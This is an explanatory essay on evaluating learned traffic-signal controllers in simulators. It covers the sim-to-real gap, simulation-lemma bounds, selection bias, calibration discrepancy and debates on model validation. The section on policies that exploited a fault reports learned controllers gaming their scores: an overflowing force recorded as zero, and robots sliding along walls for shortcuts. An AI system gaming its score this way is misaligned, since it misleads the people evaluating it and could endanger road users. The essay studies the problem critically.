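# Testing Learned Controllers for Safety-Critical Infrastructure in Simulators, and What Simulated Evidence Can Show

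## Learned controllers, and why they are tested in simulators first

A learned controller is a program that runs a physical system using a rule it has learned from data or trial and error, whereas a conventional controller follows rules that engineers wrote. Researchers are building them for traffic signals, motorway speed limits, power grids and cooling plants. The usual method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts to make high-scoring actions more likely. The resulting rule, called a policy, maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. Nearly all of this work begins in a simulator, and much of it never moves beyond one.

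Traffic signals are a convenient example because most people know what the conventional ones do. A fixed-time signal repeats a plan that engineers computed from past traffic counts. An actuated signal follows fixed rules to extend or end a green based on what its vehicle detectors register. Adaptive systems such as SCOOT and SCATS, which many cities use, continually adjust the timings using a traffic model. A learned controller doesn't need such a model while it operates, only a policy and current readings.

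Infrastructure is safety-critical when a wrong control decision can injure people or cut off a service they depend on. Traffic signals meet this definition. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to using RL at real junctions, points out that signal controllers deal with large numbers of people and that mistakes "may have fatal consequences". Most bad decisions at a junction are not fatal. A badly chosen green delays some drivers by a minute, but a green that ends with a pedestrian halfway across the road can kill. A simulator may estimate delays well but still be a poor guide to the risk of death.

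### One control step at a junction

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for an invented crossroads with ten approach lanes. They used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that is microscopic, meaning it moves each vehicle separately by rules for following other vehicles and changing lanes.

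At each decision the controller receives eighteen numbers. Ten are counts of the vehicles in each lane. The other eight are for the signal phases, and record how long the phases that are now green have been green. A phase is one movement, such as a left turn from the east, with its own green. A neural network turns these numbers into a probability for each of eight actions, where each action is a pair of phases that can run together without conflict. Some pairs are not allowed at a given moment, for instance because a minimum green has not yet run out, and a mask reduces their probability to almost zero before the controller chooses.

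The simulator then moves the traffic forward to the next decision point and returns the reward. It divides each vehicle's delay by 300 seconds, adds up the results for all vehicles on the approaches, and makes the total negative, so less delay means a higher reward. Twelve vehicles delayed for 30 seconds each give a reward of −1.2, and twenty delayed for a minute each give −4.

Learning happens at the end of each simulated hour. A second network, the critic, estimates the value V(s) of being in a state s, that is, how much reward should still follow from there. For every decision in the hour the algorithm computes

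advantage = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, s′ the state that followed and γ = 0.99 a factor that discounts later rewards slightly. A positive advantage means that the choice turned out better than the critic had predicted, so the update makes that choice more likely in similar states. The algorithm also limits how far one update can go: once the probability of an action has moved by 20 per cent in the favoured direction, further movement earns nothing. One complete run of the system, here one simulated hour, is an episode. The policy settled down before about 500 of them.

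The standard mathematical form of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) that give the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. A policy is optimal if it maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. An MDP assumes that the controller observes the whole state, that T never changes and that rewards add up. At least the first two assumptions fail at real junctions. According to Chen and colleagues, detectors buried in the road wear out, and cameras lose accuracy at night and in bad weather; demand also shifts by the hour and the season. A junction has far too many possible states for anyone to write down T, so the simulator takes its place by producing a next state whenever the program requests one.

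That substitution is the source of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a controller's performance in the simulator and in the real system. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap to four mismatches, one for each part of the control problem. The detectors may misreport the true state, the signal may carry out a command late or not at all, traffic may respond differently from simulated traffic, and the reward may not measure what the city wants. The paper measures the gap as Δ = m(real) − m(sim) for a quantity m. If m is average travel time, a positive Δ means that vehicles took longer in the real system than in the simulator. The baseline is direct transfer, which deploys the trained policy unchanged.

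A policy rarely has final control of a real traffic signal. In *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021) modelled a congested junction in the German town of Lemgo, including its buses, cyclists and pedestrians. Between the policy and the lamps they put a safety guard, a fixed rule outside the policy that blocks or replaces forbidden actions. The policy requests a phase once a second, and a logic unit, which traffic engineers programmed with the commercial software they use for real signals, checks the request. If pedestrians have not yet had their minimum green, the unit ignores the request and keeps the current phase. Training cannot weaken this rule, because it is not part of what the policy learns.

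Everything the guard does not cover depends on the reward. The Lemgo reward adds up queue lengths and the waiting times of the first vehicle in each lane and the first pedestrian at each crossing, but gives the pedestrian's wait a quarter of the weight of the vehicle's. Kwesiga and colleagues counted only total vehicle delay. Under a demand pattern that was new to it, their policy handled two left turns with just 60 vehicles an hour slightly worse than an ordinary actuated signal did, probably because so few vehicles hardly affect the total.

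### Why trials on the street are hard

An RL program improves by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and early in training most of them are bad. In a simulator, these bad actions use up computing time. Müller and colleagues ruled out learning on the street because it would impose unacceptable waiting times on road users. The survey *Leveraging reinforcement learning for dynamic traffic control* (2023) likewise found, in its own simulation experiments, serious drawbacks to methods that explore at random while they control traffic.

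Forbidding the program to try anything dangerous reduces how much it learns. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) explains, for a much simpler control problem, that a safety limit that must hold during learning restricts the program to actions already known to be safe, which reduces its exploration.

Training on a real junction would also be slow. A junction has one weekday morning rush hour per working day, or roughly 250 a year. If each training episode used one rush hour, the 500 episodes of Kwesiga and colleagues would take two years, and the 1,250 that their policy needed when they trained it on several demand patterns would take five. Müller and colleagues trained for 2,000 episodes of 70 minutes, which would take eight years. Even the 300 episodes that Al Rafi and colleagues allow each method, a small number by the standards of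 the field, would take more than a year, during which the traffic would change. Running many copies of the junction at once to save time isn't possible either. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists this among the general obstacles to learning on live systems, since often only one instance of the system exists.

Dangerous events are a separate difficulty because they are rare. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect the logs of a working system to contain very few safety violations, and add that operators often take the safety limits for granted and never write them down. A program that learns from such logs sees few examples of what it must avoid. An evaluator who watches a new controller for a month without incident has a similar problem, because ruling out a rare failure by observation takes far more trials than one junction can supply.

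Comparing two controllers on real traffic is also difficult, because they cannot both run during the same rush hour. If the old controller runs on Tuesday and the new one on Wednesday, rain, a stalled lorry or a school holiday may explain the whole difference in results. Engineers can alternate the controllers over many weeks to average out these effects, but that still doesn't show how the new controller would have handled Tuesday's traffic.

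Finally, the system's owners have to agree. Chen and colleagues argue that road authorities will not trust a learned controller without assurance that it meets standards such as minimum green times. In the United States, a federal manual governs the meaning and placement of signals but leaves the length of the yellow to "engineering judgement", and individual states add their own requirements. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that owners also tend to set a minimum level of performance before they grant access to the system. The first evidence for a new policy must therefore come from somewhere other than a live trial.

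Field trials are still possible. The 2022 review's statement that no RL signal controller had ever been deployed is out of date. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local-government programme in England, describes a pilot of AI signal control in Cambridge that built on four years of trials at 15 junctions in Greater Manchester. The supplier, VivaCity, describes its system as reinforcement learning. On motorways, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes moving a policy directly from a simulator to 67 speed-limit controllers on Interstate 24 near Nashville, with several safety guards. Some controllers have to learn from the real system's data. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the example of data-centre cooling plants, which they consider too complex to model properly.

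### What a simulator offers

Simulators address nearly all of these difficulties, starting with speed. A cluster with 32 processor cores ran the 2,000 Lemgo episodes, equivalent to 97 days of uninterrupted rush-hour traffic, in about 90 minutes. CityFlow, a simulator that its developers stripped down for RL, reportedly runs more than 20 times faster than SUMO.

A simulated rush hour can also happen twice. Random numbers decide when each vehicle appears, and a computer that starts from the same seed produces the same random numbers again. Müller and colleagues evaluated every controller on the same 20 seeds, so that each faced the same draw of traffic. The statistical gain can be large. If X and Y are the average delays under two controllers, then

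Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

If the two controllers are simulated in separate runs with different seeds, the covariance between their delays is zero. If they share seeds, an hour of heavy traffic affects both, so the covariance is positive. No street trial can pair its observations this closely. Suppose each controller's delay has a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and the correlation with shared seeds is 0.8. Sharing seeds then reduces the variance of the difference in delay from 200 to 40, so a fifth as many runs give the same precision.

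Simulators also let researchers cause failures deliberately. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) compares learned controllers when incidents disrupt the network. In one of their settings, Al Rafi and colleagues gave each lane's detector a 70 per cent chance of being disabled for the entire episode. No road authority would permit that at a working junction, but an engineer would want to know the result before a storm causes similar failures.

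### The circularity

These advantages all depend on simulated traffic behaving enough like real traffic. *Purpose in the Machine* (Chen, Carley and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of SUMO and CityFlow, calls checking this a "chicken-and-egg problem" because simulators are meant to replace the collection of real data but can't be validated without it.

Modellers use such data to calibrate a simulator and then to validate it. Calibration adjusts the simulator's parameters until its output matches measurements. Validation checks the result against measurements that were not used in the adjustment. Much research does not meet existing standards for calibration. In the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) guidance, *13.5 Calibration* does not accept default parameters as calibrated. Kwesiga and colleagues used default parameters, which was reasonable because the junction they simulated does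 not exist. The US federal guidelines in Noblis' *TAT Volume III* (2019) call for modellers to represent a range of travel conditions instead of one "average" day. According to a worked example in TxDOT's *Section 3*, sorting days into such conditions should use at least 100 days of data.

Those 100 days can be recorded at the junction as it runs now, under its old signals, with no experiment and no risk. But they cannot include traffic under the new controller. A learned policy may call phases in an order that local drivers have never met, or hold a side road on red for longer than the old plan ever did, and no recording shows how people react. The simulator therefore has the least support where the learned controller departs from current practice, and any improvement has to come from those departures. Chen and colleagues treat agreement between two simulators as a partial check, and hope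 that connected vehicles, which report their own position and speed, will make detailed validation feasible.

### Training, ranking and safety claims

How accurate a simulator has to be depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. A simulator used for training only has to produce a policy that works elsewhere, so errors that don't change the choice of action do no harm. Chen and colleagues note that RL systems may not perform better after training in a finer-grained simulator, and suggest starting in a fast one and finishing in a more faithful one. However, *Leveraging reinforcement learning for dynamic traffic control* reports experiments showing that policies trained offline depend heavily on the accuracy of the training simulator. Both can be true if the simulator has to be accurate about the things the policy responds to, such as how fast a queue clears, rather than detailed overall.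 Either way, a training simulator can be crude as long as someone tests the finished policy somewhere else.

A simulator can misjudge every controller's delay and still rank the controllers correctly. In the Lemgo model, vehicles waited an average of 37.9 seconds under the learned policy, 63.1 under a rule that always serves the longest queue, and 96.1 under fixed timings. If the simulator is wrong about the first two delays by the same amount, the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The simulator can reverse their order only if its errors for the two differ by more than the true gap between them.

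The simulator's errors may not affect both controllers equally. Unlike the hand-written rule, the learned policy has had thousands of episodes to adapt to the simulator's peculiarities, so the simulator will probably overstate its performance. Testing in a second, different simulator would expose some of this bias, but the 2023 survey found only a few studies that had separated the training environment from the testing environment. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) adds that most evaluations use idealised networks, without random demand, measurement noise or varied drivers. The choice of measure can also change which controller looks better. In Lemgo, the fixed timings produced a higher average vehicle speed than the learned policy.

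Safety claims demand the most from a simulator because they concern an absolute level of risk, such as whether serious conflicts will stay below a given rate. When two controllers are compared, errors that affect both could cancel, but a claim about an absolute level has no such comparison. Safety claims also depend on unusual behaviour, which simulators represent worst. The default vehicle-following rules in both SUMO and CityFlow descend from a model designed to avoid collisions, so a simulated junction may be free of crashes because of its simulated drivers rather than its signals. Pedestrians are often missing altogether; a survey that Chen, Fang and Sadeh cite found them in one of 160 papers on RL signal control. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses collision rate in simulated driving as its main safety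 measure, but warns that such figures are no substitute for validation in the real domain.

Some safety properties do not have this problem. The Lemgo logic unit's own rules determine whether it ever cuts a pedestrian green short, so engineers can check this against every possible request without simulating traffic. The design puts the same unit on the street controller, so the result also holds there. But whether fewer people will get hurt depends partly on what drivers do when they lose patience at a long red light, and a simulator includes that behavior only if someone has programmed it.

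## What theory says a simulated result can show

A simulator's errors matter only to the extent that they distort the score it gives a controller. Theorists have worked out how much small errors can distort that score at worst. The result looks alarming, but mostly because of cases that rarely arise on a road. Two other problems are harder to dismiss. Designers pick whichever controller scores best, and the data used to tune the simulator come from the old controller.

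### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma turns a limit on the simulator's error at each step into a limit on the error in a policy's total score. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 while studying how a program should explore an unfamiliar environment. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the standard proof and a version with a tighter limit.

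We compare a real system with a simulator that has the same states, actions and rewards, with every reward between 0 and 1. Both run the same policy, and they differ only in the probability of moving from state s to state s′, which is P(s, s′) in reality and P̂(s, s′) in the simulator. For each state s, the total variation distance between these two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. We assume this distance is at most ε in every state.

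The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the system goes next, so V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′)V(s′), and likewise for the simulated value V̂. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s, s′) − P̂(s, s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s, s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the cost of one wrong step. At most a share ε of the probability goes to the wrong states, and no two states can differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ), which is what a policy collects by earning the maximum reward for ever. The first term is therefore at most γε/(1 − γ). The second term carries over whatever error already exists in the next state. If D is the largest error in any state, this term is at most γD. So D ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γD, which rearranges to

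D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With the discount factor of 0.99 that Kwesiga and colleagues used, and an error of 1 per cent per step, the bound is 99. The highest possible value is 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10. The difference comes from the policy's horizon, which is roughly 100 steps in the first case and 10 in the second. Over a longer horizon, errors can occur at more steps and each error can affect more of the steps that follow.

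A different argument, called a coupling, improves the first figure a good deal. Run the two systems side by side, and draw their random moves jointly so that both go to the same state as often as their probabilities allow. At each step they stay together with probability at least 1 − ε, so after t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. While they are together they earn the same reward. Once they separate, their rewards can differ by at most 1 per step. Adding this up gives

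D ≤ Σ γᵗ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

This is about 50 at a discount of 0.99 and about 0.83 at 0.9. Lobel and Parr reach the same formula by tracking how much the two probability distributions overlap. The older bound is looser because it adds 1 per cent of misplaced probability at every step without limit. After 200 steps that total reaches 200 per cent, although the true figure can't exceed 87 per cent.

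Without discounting, the bounds are even weaker for long episodes. The Lemgo policy requests a phase once a second for 70 minutes, or 4,200 times. With an error of 1 per cent per request, the sharper bound allows the score to be wrong by up to 4,100 out of a maximum of 4,200. The older bound allows an error of up to 88,000.

### Why a large bound need not mean a large error

No proof can lower the bound of 50, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In a traffic version of that case, a simulated junction works perfectly and earns a reward of 1 at every decision, for a total value of 100. At each decision, the real junction has a 1 per cent chance of permanent gridlock, after which it earns nothing, so its value is about 50, or about 50 less than in simulation.

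Real gridlocks eventually clear. If this one lasted ten decisions on average, the same 1 per cent error per step would make a difference of 8.3 points instead of 50, and if it lasted a single decision, the difference would be about 1 point. The effect of the error depends on how much the states that the simulator confuses differ in value, and for how long. On a quiet road, the next green light clears a few extra vehicles and the error disappears. Close to capacity, the same few vehicles may lengthen every queue until the rush hour ends, so a simulator that is good enough for quiet mid-morning traffic may not be good enough for the rush hour.

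Total variation is also a strict measure of error. If the simulator puts a car 41.0 metres from the stop line and the real car is at 41.1, with no randomness in either, the distance between the two predictions is 100 per cent, the maximum, even though no signal controller would act differently because of ten centimetres. Lobel and Parr mention related bounds that suit such cases better, for systems that respond smoothly to small changes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness result that, since better analysis won't shrink the gap, researchers should change what they train the simulator to get right.

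The lemma's main weakness is that it assumes ε is known. For a junction, nobody knows ε, because it has to hold in every state the new policy might reach, and recordings cover only the states that the old signals produced. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the error at each step into two parts. A response error is a wrong reward for a state that the policy does reach, such as the wrong delay for a queue of twelve. A state-displacement error arises when the policy reaches different states from those in the simulation, such as a queue of twelve where the simulator had six. An engineer can look for response errors in existing recordings if they include queues of twelve, but displacement builds up only when the new policy is running.

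The lemma also compares one policy in two systems, whereas a designer wants to know how much worse the trained policy is than the best one available. That loss can be twice the bound, D, because the simulator may score the best policy up to D too low and the trained policy up to D too high. At a discount of 0.9, the loss can reach 1.65 points out of 10. A randomly chosen policy is unlikely to be overrated by the full D, but training selects policies that score well in the simulator, which favors overrated ones.

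### Choosing the best score also chooses errors

Suppose ten policies each have a true average delay of 40 seconds, and the simulator's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The designer keeps the policy with the lowest simulated delay. The lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen policy has an average simulated delay of 32.3 seconds, which is 7.7 seconds below its true delay.

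The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 12.5 seconds with a hundred policies and 16.2 with a thousand. It shrinks when the policies share errors. If the errors for any two of the ten policies have a correlation of 0.8, the bias falls from 7.7 seconds to 3.4. A bias of 7.7 seconds would be too small to account for the Lemgo result, where the learned policy beat the longest-queue rule by 25 seconds, but it would be large enough to obscure a genuine improvement of five.

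Testing the winning controller again on new random seeds removes the part of the bias that came from lucky draws of traffic. It doesn't remove bias from errors in the simulator, which are the same in every run.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimisation bias. They study robots, for which the simulator's masses, friction coefficients and time delays are uncertain. The designer draws n sets of these parameters from a probability distribution and trains on the n simulators that result. Let Ĵₙ(θ) be the average score of policy θ on those n simulators, and J(θ) its average over the whole distribution. The bias is

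b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

and it is never negative. To see why, take the policy that is truly best. On any particular draw of simulators, the winning policy scores at least as well as this one, because otherwise it would not have won. Averaged over many draws, the truly best policy scores exactly max J(θ), so the winners must average at least that much. The argument doesn't require the simulator to lean in any direction. Parameter errors that are perfectly balanced around the truth still produce optimistic scores.

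Their worked example is a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The passenger doesn't know which planet it is, can adjust only the extension of the spring, and wants to fly as low as possible on average. The planets differ in gravity and in the stiffness and pre-extension of the spring. If the passenger chooses the extension that gives the lowest average height over 30 random draws of the planet, that height is on average about 0.9 metres below the lowest true average any extension can achieve. This bias shrinks as the number of draws grows.

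Muratore and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop training. Their algorithm trains a candidate policy on one set of random simulators, then trains several rivals on fresh sets. It compares the candidate with each rival on the rival's own simulators, using the same random seeds for both. If the rivals outperform the candidate by too much, the candidate has adapted to its training set, and the algorithm starts again with more simulators. Once it stops, the designer has an approximate statistical guarantee that the policy will lose no more than a chosen amount of performance in another system from the same distribution. They report that policies trained this way worked without further training on two laboratory machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and another that balances a pole on a cart.

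The condition "from the same distribution" is demanding, and varying a simulator's parameters does not account for what the simulator leaves out. Varying the friction coefficient prepares a policy for unexpected friction, but not for a loose bearing that the equations omit. Similarly, varying drivers' reaction times at a simulated junction does not prepare a policy for pedestrians if the simulator has none.

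### Policies that exploited a fault

The example of the ten policies assumes that the simulator's errors affect a policy's score only by chance. But every update a learning algorithm makes moves the policy towards higher scores, including scores that exist only because of a fault in the simulator.

In the late 1990s the software engineer Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design controllers for a system that brakes landing aircraft. The score penalised large forces on the plane. Some of the evolved programs applied a force that would have wrecked a real aircraft, but it was so large that the number overflowed. The simulator recorded it as zero and gave those programs a perfect score.

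In a 2020 study, Abhishek Kadian and colleagues built a virtual copy of a laboratory and tested nine navigation policies in the copy and on a real robot in the laboratory. The correlation between success in simulation and success in the laboratory was only 0.18, largely because a simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts that a real robot could not. After they changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.84. Sliding hadn't helped all nine policies equally, so the original simulator was a poor guide even to which policies were better.

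According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a correlation close to zero on this measure indicates that the policy exploited the simulator. Unlike the bias calculation of Muratore and colleagues, this measure needs trials in the real system. The same review reports a hypothesis from 2010 that the highest-scoring simulated solutions often depend on whatever the simulator models badly. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) therefore recommends optimising both a policy's score in simulation and the accuracy of the simulation for that policy. The designer estimates accuracy from a few transfers to the real robot, then picks the best-scoring policy above a minimum accuracy, accepting a lower simulated score.

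The same behaviour could also occur in traffic control. Simulated drivers who follow collision-avoiding rules will brake in time however abruptly the lights change, so a policy that saves a second by switching abruptly isn't penalised for the risk. A safety guard that enforces the yellow and the minimum green prevents the crudest versions of this, but it can't protect against a fault that nobody has noticed.

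### Fitting the past with the wrong parameters

The obvious remedy is to calibrate the simulator more carefully. But calibration can hide a fault as well as remove one.

Suppose a simulator has queued drivers set off at full speed the instant the light turns green. Real drivers lose two seconds at the start, then cross the line at a rate of one every two seconds. The old signal always gives 30-second greens, so the detectors count (30 − 2)/2 = 14 vehicles per green. The modeller matches this count by setting the simulated gap between vehicles to 2.14 seconds. The simulator would match another month of data from the same signal equally well, so it would pass validation even though the gap is wrong and the starting delay is missing.

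A policy trained in this simulator can switch often without penalty, because simulated traffic loses no time to starting at each new green. It may settle on ten-second greens, for which the simulator predicts 4.7 vehicles per green and the street delivers 4. The simulator therefore overestimates the new controller's throughput per green by 17 per cent, even though it was accurate for everything the old controller did.

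Statisticians call the missing part model discrepancy. In 2001 Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method of calibration that allows for it, and illustrated the method with data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. In their framework a measurement zᵢ, taken under conditions xᵢ, is

zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + eᵢ

where η is the simulator's output with parameters θ, δ the discrepancy and eᵢ the measurement error. Ordinary calibration leaves out δ, which amounts to assuming that the simulator would be perfect if only the parameters were right.

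O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows what follows with a machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator says that work is βx. In reality friction reduces it to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), so the true β, the efficiency at very low effort, is 0.65. The estimate depends on which efforts the data cover:

| Range of effort in the data | Estimate of β with unlimited data |
|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.605 |
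| 0.1 to 4 | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.529 |

More data makes the analyst far more confident in a wrong estimate without making it more accurate. With 11 observations between 2 and 6, the estimate is 0.533 and its standard error is 0.023. With 91, the estimate is 0.528 and its standard error is 0.007.

Using the true parameter value would make the prediction worse. At an effort of 6, the machine produces 3.0 units of work. A simulator calibrated on efforts up to 4 predicts 3.4, while the same simulator with the true β of 0.65 predicts 3.9, because the wrong value partly made up for the missing friction. O'Hagan's second example, an object that heats up and then cools, also shows that a more accurate parameter can come with a worse prediction. When the simulator is calibrated on readings from times 0.4 to 4, the widest of the three ranges O'Hagan tried, it predicts a peak temperature of 11.9, close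 to the true 12.2, but overstates the initial heating rate by more than a quarter. When it is calibrated only on early readings, it gets the heating rate nearly right but predicts a peak of 19.4.

O'Hagan models δ as a Gaussian process, a flexible random curve fitted to the data. Adding δ makes predictions accurate within the range of the observations, and they improve with more data. Far outside that range, the data contain no information about δ, so the prediction reverts to that of the faulty simulator. The parameters also remain uncertain, because for any value of θ, some discrepancy curve δ makes the simulator's output plus δ match reality exactly. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, likewise describe the method as unstable for finding parameters but more robust for prediction.

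Knowledge of the fault does help. When O'Hagan specified that the discrepancy is zero at zero effort and grows more negative as effort increases, as friction would suggest, the estimates improved. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, recovered the true value only with realistic assumptions of this kind, and argue that the finding is general. It still holds after a decade of further methods. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) repeats that reliable extrapolation needs meaningful information about the discrepancy. At a junction, such information might come from an engineer who knows that the simulator ignores starting delays and so makes short greens look better than they are. It might also come from running the old signal for a few weeks with greens of varying length, which would have exposed the fault in the example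 above at little risk.

Predicting how a new controller will perform means extrapolating from data collected under the old one. If drivers react to the new controller by taking another route or jumping the light, δ changes, and no amount of data from the old signal would have revealed its new form. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships estimated under one government policy may not hold under another.

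The old controller's influence on records has been measured in internet video, although there it concerns network conditions more than human habits. Streaming services use algorithms that choose the picture quality from moment to moment. *CausalSim* (2022) tests whether simulators built from the logs of some algorithms can predict how another will perform. For one target algorithm, two conventional simulators predicted well only when the logs came from an algorithm that performed much like it. A third simulator, designed to remove the old algorithm's influence from the logs, came close to the true result whichever logs it used. The bias can therefore sometimes be corrected, but the researchers could confirm this only because they also had real sessions under the target algorithm, which a city considering a new signal controller does not have.

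### Whether anyone can verify a simulator

Some critics go further and deny that agreement with data can ever establish that a simulator is right. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) is the classic statement of this view. It was written about models of groundwater and nuclear waste, when American agencies were calling such models "validated" to justify a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

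Their argument starts from logic. To verify something is to show that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where nothing outside can interfere. A model of the ground is open because its inputs are partly unknown, its measurements rest on further assumptions, and processes it omits may affect the outcome. If its prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in any of these supporting assumptions. If its prediction succeeds, the modeller is in a worse position, because a different model might have predicted the same thing, and two errors may have cancelled out. Inferring that the model is true because its prediction came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, finding someone at home does not show that it is raining, even if they always stay at home when it rains, because they may also stay at home in sunshine.

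Many successful predictions of different kinds can still raise the probability that a model is sound. Oreskes and colleagues call this confirmation, and insist that it is always partial. They sharply criticise the usual practice of calibrating on half of the data and checking on the other half, because the check usually fails, the modeller adjusts the parameters again, and the second half becomes part of the calibration. This objection is to how people carry out the procedure, and a modeller who sets data aside, tests once and reports the result does learn something. The best evidence Oreskes and colleagues give concerns forecasts of the future. They cite a review of five groundwater models that later researchers compared with what had actually happened. None had predicted accurately, either because the modellers had misconceived the system or because it had changed in ways they did not foresee.

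A junction is open in the same sense, since roadworks, a new school or a popular navigation app can change its traffic. The argument implies that no simulator can be called "validated" for all uses, but its proponents still value models for exploring "what if" questions and challenging accepted ideas.

Other modellers thought the standard too strict. Rykiel (1996) found that ecologists had variously called validation essential, impossible, and possible only in the negative sense that a model can fail. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker proposes testing the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Parker argues that nobody needs to test whether a model is true, because all models simplify and so everyone knows from the start that it is not. Parker considers talk of confirming "the model" even dangerous, because success in one use then leads people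 to trust it in others without justification.

Parker calls a model adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. For example, a traffic simulator might be adequate for finding which of two signal plans gives less delay at one junction on dry weekday mornings, when the city's engineers run it on 20 random seeds with this year's traffic counts. It may be inadequate for the same comparison at a junction with trams, or for predicting collisions anywhere. Climate scientists already judge models by purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some recent climate models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

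On this view, it is acceptable for a model's errors to cancel out, as long as they do so reliably. That makes it hard to judge the parts of a model separately. Parker (2024), in a handbook chapter also called *Model Evaluation*, lists this problem among the general obstacles to evaluating models. The problem matters for learned controllers in particular, because a policy that exploits one error may upset its balance with another.

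Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated this reply. Analysts at Yucca Mountain had already proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this begs the question of whether the regulations are adequate. They also worried that people could relax the criterion until the model met it, and asked who decides what is acceptable. Parker's definition does not settle this and is not meant to. It separates the choice of purpose from the test so that others can dispute the choice. Fixing the purpose before seeing the results guards against choosing a convenient one. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises a related difficulty from microbiology, where the people who produce the data are often not the ones who use them. The same could happen with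 a general-purpose traffic simulator, whose developers can't test it for every purpose a city might have.

Although they use different terms, both sides deny that a good fit to past data guarantees a good prediction. They disagree about whether a test can ever justify relying on a model, and the answer depends largely on which tests are possible. Parker distinguishes direct tests, in which people try the model in the type of use they care about, from indirect tests, in which they try it in other situations and argue from the similarity. Directly testing a model of how radioactive material spreads after a reactor breach would require a breach, so its users test it on other materials in other places. If the land around the reactor is hillier than at the test sites, a good result gives only weak support for using the model there.

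The direct way to test a simulator's forecast for a learned signal controller is to run the controller on the street and compare the outcome, but the simulator was meant to make that trial unnecessary. Before such a trial, the evidence is indirect and comes from how well the simulator reproduced traffic under the old signals or after earlier changes of signal plan at similar junctions. The plan changes are better evidence because they test whether the simulator can predict the effect of an intervention.

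When the evidence is too weak to support using a model for an ambitious purpose, Parker suggests trying a less demanding purpose. Climate models that can't forecast warming within a stated margin may still show what could happen. A traffic simulator that can't predict how often a policy will strand pedestrians on a central island may still show that the policy can strand them, and an engineer who has seen this in simulation knows what to look for on the street. A simulation in which no pedestrian is stranded is much weaker evidence that the policy can't strand one, because the simulator may leave out the sequence of events that would cause it.

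## Tests inside one traffic simulator

Most published evidence for learned signal controllers comes from studies that use one simulator both to train the policy and to compare it with conventional signals. SUMO is the usual choice, although Chen and colleagues report growing use of CityFlow. The results mostly favour the learned controllers on delay, but they contain almost no information about crashes because the simulated drivers follow the collision-avoiding rules mentioned earlier.

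### How SUMO and CityFlow move traffic

Both programs store the road network as a graph. Junctions are the nodes, and each one-way stretch of road between two junctions is an edge with one or more lanes. Inside a junction, links join each incoming lane to the lanes a driver can enter from it. In CityFlow's *Roadnet File Format*, these links are called lanelinks and are grouped into roadlinks that the signals open and close.

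Demand consists of flows, groups of vehicles with the same route and characteristics. An entry in CityFlow's *Flow File Format* gives the vehicle's size, top speed, acceleration and braking, the smallest gap its driver accepts, and the headway, the time the driver tries to keep behind the vehicle in front. SUMO can also draw routes and vehicle types at random.

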